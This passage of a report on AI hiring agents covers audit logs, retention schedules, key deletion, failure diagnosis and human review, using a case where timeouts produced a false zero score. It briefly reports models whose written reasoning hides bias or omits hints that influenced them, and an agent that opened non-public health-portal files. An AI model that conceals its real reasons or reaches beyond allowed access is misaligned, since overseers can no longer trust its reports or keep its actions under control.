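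According to VDE, the draft also requires logs to record failed operations, retries, fallbacks and escalation. A log that met this requirement would show both timeouts and the default zero. VDE's list of topics for prEN 18229-1 includes choosing events through risk management, monitoring by providers and deployers, and the content of the instructions for use.

The draft is less helpful on how long to keep the log. VDE reports that only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage, so the employer still has to consult the statutes. The timing is also unhelpful, as the catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC draft lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition, less than six months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

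### Logging everything

The best argument for full logging is that people can't predict what a reviewer will need. The ISO/IEC draft notes in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A selective log could easily omit details such as the source of the candidate's score.

Storage hardly affects the argument, even for a large employer. Suppose that 50,000 people apply in a year and that the agent creates 40 action records for each of them. At 524 bytes per record, the average in Shah and Kathrotia's test, the total is

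50,000 × 40 × 524 bytes = 1,048,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

Four years of such records would fit on a cheap memory stick, not counting the content behind them, such as CVs and the model's full input. That content would add 40 GB a year if it averaged 20 KB per record. Screenshots would add about 400 GB a year if they averaged 200 KB each.

The main argument against full logging is the risk of a leak, which Cobbe and colleagues also raise. Evidence scattered across five systems is harder for both reviewers and thieves to collect. A joined log would let one attacker take 50,000 people's CVs, test scores and perhaps requests for disability adjustments, already sorted by person. The employer would have rejected most of these people, so they would bear the risk of a breach without having got the job.

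A full log would also record staff behaviour in detail, including how long each recruiter looked at a screen and how often she overrode the agent. The National Law Review guide warns that monitoring which discourages employees from organising or complaining together may lead to charges under US labour law, and that Maine and some other states limit employee surveillance. Monitoring could also weaken review, because a recruiter who knows that her manager counts her overrides may stop making them.

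Much of this conflict goes away if the employer decides separately what to record and how long to keep it readable. A log's value for answering unforeseen questions depends on what the harness writes at the time, while the risks depend heavily on how long the content stays readable and how many people can read it. The employer can therefore log generously and strictly limit both. Some data should still never enter the log, such as passwords and anything the purpose statement forbids the agent to use. If an attacker also got the keys, a breach in the first few months would still expose nearly as much as it would without these limits.

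### Different periods for different records

An employer in the EU might use a schedule like the one below, which assumes the AI Act's minimum retention period applies. A US employer would have to keep every hiring record in the schedule for at least one year, or at least four years in California.

| Type of record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that no decision about a person relied on, such as a search for a free meeting room | 6 months | The AI Act's minimum |
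| A rejection and everything it relied on | 12 months, or until the last day for a claim if that is later | Complaints can arrive late |
| Purpose statements, versions, approvals of the agent and the register of owners | The agent's lifetime plus the longest period above | Older action records make no sense without them |
| A log of who read which records | 24 months | It has to outlast the content that people read |
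| Small records without names or content | No fixed end | They support counts and the hash chain |

The second row is easy to get wrong. Two failed requests for a score look like the most disposable entries in the whole log, since they changed nothing and returned nothing. A schedule based only on the type of action would probably delete them early. Retention should instead follow the links between records:

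period for a record = the longest period of any decision that relied on it

The timeouts triggered the default, and the rejection relied on it, so the records of the failed requests must be kept as long as the record of the rejection. The harness can apply this rule automatically only if it recorded how these events were linked.

### Deleting content by deleting keys

The small records in the last row can outlive the content if the harness separates the two from the start. One way to do this has five steps:

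1. When an application arrives, a key service creates two random secret keys for it. The service runs apart from the log and has different administrators.
2. For each action, the harness encrypts the content with one of the keys. The content includes the application, the score, the exact time, the model's input and any receipt from another system.
3. The harness writes a small record with the date, the type of action, the software versions, the result of any rule check, and the category of the score's source ("vendor" or "default"). The record also contains a digest of the encrypted content and a tag in place of the application number.
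4. The small record goes into the hash chain, and the encrypted content goes into ordinary storage.
5. When the period ends, the key service deletes both keys.

The tag is a keyed hash, which is a digest that depends on a secret key as well as on the data:

tag = HMAC(*k*, application number || record number)

HMAC is a standard way to build a keyed hash, and *k* is the second of the application's keys. An ordinary hash of the application number would be open to the guessing attack described earlier, since a laptop could try all 50,000 numbers in about a second. With HMAC, that attack fails unless the attacker has *k*. The employer can still find a candidate's records by getting *k* from the key service and calculating the tags for record numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on.

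Deleting the keys makes every encrypted copy of the content unreadable, including copies in backups from which nobody could easily remove one person's data. At 32 bytes each, the keys for all 50,000 applications take up only a few megabytes. But a forgotten copy of the keys would undo the deletion, so the key service's backups have to expire quickly. Deleting the keys also doesn't affect content that somebody has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, such as in a report for a manager.

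The hash chain is still valid after the deletion because it covers the small record and the digest inside it, and neither has changed. If the harness had chained the full text, removing one candidate's data would have broken the chain and looked like tampering.

After deletion, the employer could still tell how many rejections in March used a default score and which version of the harness was running, but it could no longer find out whom it had rejected or answer a complaint from one of them. A retention period that is too short is therefore just as harmful under this design as under any other.

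### Whether the remaining hash is personal data

If the remaining tags and digests still count as personal data, the employer can't keep them indefinitely. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered this problem in its guidelines on blockchains, where deletion is especially hard. In its April 2025 consultation draft, the Board wrote that hashing or encrypting personal data generally doesn't make it anonymous. But if the data on the chain doesn't identify anyone directly, deleting the information elsewhere that makes identification possible may leave the rest anonymous.

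Under this approach, the tag is personal data for as long as the employer has *k*. Once *k* is gone, whether the tag is still personal data depends on whether someone could identify the candidate another way, and an employer could easily leave information that makes this possible. If the small record contained the exact time, 14:03:19, anyone could match it to the status change one second later in the applicant-tracking system. The receipt for change 90311 would be even easier to match, so both belong in the encrypted content. The record number in the formula also helps, because it gives each of a candidate's 40 records a different tag. If the records shared one tag, an unusual sequence of actions might be enough to single someone out.

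Two of the protections against tampering need care because they can put hashes where the employer can't delete them. If the rejection email includes the hash of its action record, anyone who has the email can find the matching small record. The employer would have to delete its own copy of the email on the same schedule, but the candidate may keep theirs forever. A public ledger is riskier because nobody can erase it. The employer should publish only the root of a hash tree that covers hundreds of small records, never a hash of one person's data.

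Anonymity also depends on what other information people can get, which can change after the employer has deleted its keys. An employer that isn't confident the small records will stay anonymous should set a date for deleting them too. It would lose little by deleting them after ten years.

### Legal holds and logged access

A legal hold is an instruction to suspend deletion of particular records. In this design, it can be a flag in the key service that blocks the deletion of certain keys. On 20 October, the employer should set the flag for the whole vacancy, because the duties that follow a formal complaint cover the other candidates too. If 300 people applied, the hold would protect 600 keys.

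The key service can't stop the other systems from deleting their own records, so the employer has to send the hold to the assessment vendor and to whoever runs the applicant-tracking system, the calendar and the email, and keep their confirmations. A hold also can't restore records that have already been deleted. If the vendor deletes failed requests after 90 days, its two entries disappeared in June, and only a contract clause could have prevented that.

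Each hold should also have a named person who can lift it and a date for its next review. Otherwise, the employer will gradually build up the permanent store of candidate data that the retention schedule was meant to prevent.

Because nobody can read the content without a key, the key service is a good place to control and record access. Each request should include the reader's name, the application and a reason, such as a complaint number. The service should refuse a manager's request for keys to count a recruiter's overrides, since that isn't what the log is for. It should also limit how many keys it releases at once. A reviewer investigating one complaint needs the keys for one application, or perhaps for the 300 in the same vacancy, so a request for all 50,000 should fail automatically and alert the owner.

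## How people use the records to review decisions

Once the key service has released the candidate's records, a reviewer can start looking for the cause of the bad outcome behind the complaint of 20 October. People also use records to assess a rejection before it is sent, and to search hundreds of applications for a fault that can't be seen in any single one.

### Finding the step that caused the rejection

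In the hiring case, the reviewer traces the rejection back to the default zero and the two timeouts. If the records contain the source of each input and the links between steps, this is a short search that needs no AI.

Without those fields, somebody has to read the whole run and judge where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard this is in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. For each run, three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The work took 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

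Zhang and colleagues then gave the task to a language model, GPT-4o. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was the best method for finding the responsible agents, at 53.5%, but it found only 8.7% of the responsible steps, below the 11.6% expected from random guessing. Going step by step found the most steps, at 14.2%.

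*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses traces in the format of ordinary monitoring software. The 148 traces contain 841 labeled errors, from invented facts to timeouts, and a model has to identify the location and type of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

Newer methods do much better:

| Test | Best early result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, responsible agent | 53.5% | 68.5–72.3% |
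| Who&When, responsible step | 14.2% | 48.9–52.7% |
| TRAIL, place and type of error | 11% | 61.6% and 63.8% on its two parts |

The newer Who&When figures come from Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*. In their method, a language model maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each possible error came from and what relied on it, and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. When the final stage received the same suspicious steps without the links showing how errors spread, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This fits the 240-trajectory experiment described earlier, which found that links between inputs and outputs mattered most.

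Better models account for only part of the improvement, since the three original methods found 14.7–37.5% of the steps with the same new models. Long runs are still a serious problem, as DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps. It reached 76.3–80.3% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but researchers planted the errors in that benchmark, which may make them easier to find than natural ones.

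The newer TRAIL figures need more caution. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) judged each step separately and then combined the results. The same model, GPT-5.4, scored 14.6% and 1.4% when it read each trace all at once, so dividing the work helps. But Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks and were testing the company's own framework. Their score is also the share of reported errors that were correct, so missed errors do not lower it, even though a missed error may be the one that matters for a rejected candidate.

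More complete logs also make it easier to find the cause of a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete traces. With the full trace, their standard method found 66% of the responsible agents and 30% of the responsible steps. With only the agents' outputs, it found 54% and 17%. They also estimate that a developer could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When runs, which contain only outputs, so some of the poor early results were due to incomplete logs.

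Which step counts as responsible also depends on the definition. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues choose a later step if someone there was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. Suppose a recruiter had been required to check every missing score and had approved this rejection anyway. The responsible step would be the default zero under the first definition and her approval under the second. Both faults need fixing, but if a report named only one, the employer could blame the wrong person.

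An employer can use these tools to decide where to look first in a long agent run. On natural failures, the tools identify the correct step about 50% of the time at best, so a person still has to check the suggestion against the records before anybody acts on it.

### From a claim back to its evidence

Reviewers often start from a claim that they want to verify, such as "the candidate scored below the pass mark". Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, built a tool for this. It turns the log of an agent's session into a graph with three layers:

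1. **Trace records** are the messages, tool calls and results of the session. Ordinary code extracts them and keeps a pointer to the original log.
2. **Evidence nodes** group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
3. **Workflow nodes** group the evidence into phases of work, such as inspecting data or validating a result.

A language model builds the upper two layers and adds labeled links. For example, a step *uses* a file, *produces* a table or is *checked by* a test, and a result *supports* a claim. A reviewer can start at the final claim, follow the links back and open the original records at any point.

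For the rejection, the links would connect the claim to the default zero but not to a reply from the vendor. A reviewer who noticed that no reply was linked would have found the fault.

Kim and colleagues give two worked examples, both from sessions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

In the first, the agent cleaned a dataset of hourly air-quality readings and described the typical daily pattern in a short report, two tables and a plot. Its first script failed because an optional component was missing. The graph linked the failure, the repair and the successful rerun to the final report.

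In the second example, the agent added a route-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library. Only after the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, then added a safeguard and another test. The finished code doesn't show these separate stages, but a reviewer could use the graph to see which test covered which part.

The examples are good evidence that such a graph can be built from real sessions and that it leads back to the original records. Kim and colleagues ran no user study, so the examples don't show whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with the graph. They also did not measure how many links were correct, and they acknowledge that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong. In the hiring case, a model might link the vendor's service to the score only because the request came just before it. Since the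 harness already stores the source of each input, the employer can draw that link with ordinary code and use a model only for the looser connections.

### The model's stated reasons

Reviewers will be tempted to start with the model's stated reason for its proposal because it is the easiest part of the record to read. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text known as a chain of thought. To define when this text can be trusted, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls it faithful if the input affects the answer through the written reasoning, and unfaithful if the model can get from the input to the answer without using that reasoning.

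In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked leading models whether to interview job candidates and told them not to discriminate. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a company's culture or a limit to the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' reasoning contained only neutral-sounding justifications, so someone who read it one case at a time would have found nothing wrong. Karvonen and Marks found the bias only by comparing decisions on applications that differed in their demographic signals.

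Other experiments slip a hint into a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Anthropic researchers did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Later summaries of their results differ. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts disclosure at well under 20% of cases, while *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. In both summaries, models often left out something that had influenced them. The omissions may also be selective, so a stated reason that includes one influence may still omit another. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

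In tests of 18 models on anonymised CVs, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some of them.

Amy Deng and Sydney Von Arx of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argue in a 2025 post that a model's written reasoning can be highly informative even when it is "unfaithful". It is more useful for finding errors than for ruling them out. A line such as "no score available, assuming zero" gives the reviewer something definite to check against the inputs, but a line such as "below the pass mark" doesn't show that the agent decided correctly.

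A reviewer can test whether an input drove a decision by changing it and running the model many times. One rerun proves little because outputs vary. If the employer still has the model version and its saved input, it could disconnect every tool and run the model 100 times with the score of 0 and 100 times with "no score received". If the model proposed rejection 97 times in the first group and 8 times in the second, the zero mattered, because chance would not produce a difference that large. The employer could check for discrimination in the same way by changing only the candidate's name.

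### Approving a rejection before it happens

Many employers rely on a person to catch such problems. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The ICO found that many employers probably rely on solely automated decisions. Both findings can be true, because a person can click "approve" without being meaningfully involved.

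Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how much protection human review gives. They had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations in a total of 1,526 rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified and had work histories of similar quality. Two of these were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth candidate was unqualified.

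Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. In some circumstances, the recommendations influenced even participants who thought they were poor or unimportant. When participants took a test of unconscious associations beforehand, they selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but most of the bias remained.

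The 90% probably overstates how often recruiters follow a bad recommendation in general. The candidates were fictional and about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. A recruiter who will have to work with the new employee has more reason to disagree. But participants had 48 seconds per CV, and a recruiter with 300 applications may have less time.

The experiment also shows how people who review approvals later could miss bias. Because the candidates were equally qualified, each choice was defensible, and the bias appeared only in the comparison between rounds with and without recommendations. A record showing only that somebody approved each rejection would not have been enough to detect it.

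An employer should therefore record more about each approval, while recognising what each sign can't establish:

| What to record | What it can establish | Its limit |
|---|---|---|
| The words on the reviewer's screen | Whether the reviewer could have known that the score was missing | The reviewer may not have read them |
| The reviewer's own view, entered before the recommendation appears | How often the recommendation changed it | The first answer may be careless |
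| Time from opening the case to deciding | That some approvals were too fast for any reading | An open page may be unattended, and easy cases are quick |
| Overrides, with reasons | Whether anyone ever disagrees with the agent | A low rate has several explanations |

Review times are most informative at the extremes. If a recruiter approved 60 rejections in 10 minutes, she spent an average of 10 seconds on each and can't have read all 60 CVs. If she spent six minutes on each, she may have read them carefully or been doing something else.

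Override rates are harder to interpret. Suppose a recruiter overrides 2 of an agent's 200 recommendations, a rate of 1%. The rate would be the same whether the agent made two mistakes and she caught both, or it made 20 and she missed at least 18.

The employer can separate these explanations with two tests. It can add invented applications with known faults to the queue, such as 20 with missing scores, and count how many the recruiters catch. It can also hide the recommendation in a random tenth of real cases until the recruiter has decided, then compare the rejection rates, much as Wilson and colleagues did. The employer should use the results to improve the screen and the process. If managers use them to rank recruiters, the recruiters will soon learn to override a recommendation now and then for appearance's sake.

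### A pattern across 700 applications

Some faults are almost invisible in individual cases. Suppose that the employer is in the United States and that 700 people apply for one type of job over several months. The employer selects 120 of 400 non-Hispanic applicants for interview and 66 of 300 Hispanic applicants:

120/400 = 30%  66/300 = 22%  22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

The four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978, treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a selection process may be harming a group. This rule of thumb doesn't by itself prove discrimination. Selecting six more Hispanic applicants would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80. A statistical test adds some confidence, because a gap this large would arise only about 2% of the time if both groups had the same chance of selection.

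The rule's practical force has weakened. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies wrote and can withdraw. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a group. Applicants can still sue over disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, which an executive order can't repeal. An employer should check the guidelines' current status before citing them, but the calculation is a useful warning either way.

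The ratio doesn't explain the gap. For that, the employer needs the field for the source of each score. Suppose many Hispanic applicants took a Spanish version of the test, which the vendor ran on a slower server:

| | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 |
| Score came from the default | 8 (2%) | 84 (28%) |
| Score came from the vendor | 392 | 216 |
| Selected | 120 | 66 |
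| Selected, as a share of those with a vendor's score | 30.6% | 30.6% |

The gap disappears among applicants with a real score, so the timeouts explain it. The fix is to remove the default and repair the server, not to change the pass mark. If the 84 applicants whose requests timed out had been selected at the same rate as the others, about 26 would have got an interview. This is only an estimate, since those applicants might differ in other ways. The employer should also repeat the comparison for each vacancy, because combined totals can create or hide a gap.

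This analysis needs data on ethnicity, which the agent must not use for selection. A separate analyst with permission for equality monitoring can join the two sets of records and report only the totals. The analyst has to do this before the employer deletes the keys, because afterwards no one can match the small remaining records to a group.

Automated diagnosis may be more useful for finding patterns across runs than for explaining a single failure. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about individual runs, but all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one system.

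### Records that nobody reads

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a calculation of this kind. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), by the New York State Comptroller, examines how well the city enforces the law.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. One likely reason is that when the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. Candidates may also not know that a tool assessed them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. These were not proven violations, but the difference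 is large enough to suggest that the department's review was too shallow.

Delay can be just as damaging. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and had not discovered it earlier from any records that existed.

Audit detection latency, introduced earlier, ends when somebody could establish a violation from the record, but the people affected depend on when somebody actually does. An employer can shorten the delay between the two by assigning a named person to review the records regularly and by setting alerts for conditions that should be rare. In the example above, an alert whenever more than 2% of a week's scores came from the default would probably have exposed the slow server within days. The alert should go to the owner, who has the power to suspend the agent.

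### Explaining and correcting the rejection

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those used in recruitment. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The candidate rejected in March probably couldn't rely on this right, because the rules for hiring systems were delayed and existing systems are exempt, but it's still a sensible standard to follow.

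A candidate rejected because of a software error could be told: "Our software requested your result from the test provider twice and received no reply. It then entered a score of 0 by mistake and rejected your application. No person checked the decision." The candidate needs no knowledge of language models to understand or dispute this. "Your score was below the pass mark" would be inadequate because it leaves out the error.

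The GDPR adds a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which covers the false zero. Under Article 19, the employer must also report the correction to everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Otherwise, a recruitment agency that received the rejection, for example, might keep treating the candidate as someone who failed the test. If the candidate asks, the employer must identify those recipients. The linked records are the best source for a list of them.

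The employer then has to undo the rejection in each system:

| System | Correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Remove the default, cancel any waiting retries and add a correction linked to the original record | The original record |
| Assessment vendor | Request the result again, or arrange a new test if there is none | The two failed requests |
| Applicant-tracking system | Replace the zero with "no score received" and reopen the application | The history of both changes |
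| Calendar | Book a new interview | The cancelled event |
| Email | Send a correction with the case reference | The first email, in the candidate's inbox |

A recruiter should reopen the application only after someone removes the default, or the agent could reject the candidate again that night. Corrections should be new entries that name the person who made them, because overwriting the zero would destroy the evidence of the fault.

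The agent's memory may also need correcting. Shah and Kathrotia point out that removing steps from a model's prompt does not reverse a change to a file or a message already sent. They also cite tests in which data left on the model's server after a cancelled branch of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding that data fixed every one. If the hiring agent has saved a note that this candidate failed the test, the employer should revoke it.

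Finally, the employer should look for other applicants affected by the same problem. If this candidate were one of the 92 applicants with a default score in the example above, the other 91 would deserve the same correction, whether or not they had complained.

### Harm that cannot be undone

By October, someone else may have the job, and the candidate may have turned down other chances or given up on the field. For this candidate, the objection that records come too late is largely right. The records can support an apology, compensation or an interview for another post, but they can't restore the lost opportunity.

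The objection is a strong reason to act earlier, and the same records make that possible. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which holding external actions for validation reduced irreversible mistakes. The employer could hold each rejection for 48 hours, leaving the interview in the calendar and sending nothing to the candidate. A nightly check could then find every pending rejection whose score didn't come from the vendor. Rejected candidates would wait two more days for the news, which is a minor drawback.

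Delaying an action helps only if someone or something checks it in the meantime, and some actions can't wait. A good record doesn't justify letting the agent act alone when a mistake would be severe and permanent. In those cases, the employer should require meaningful approval first or withhold the permission.
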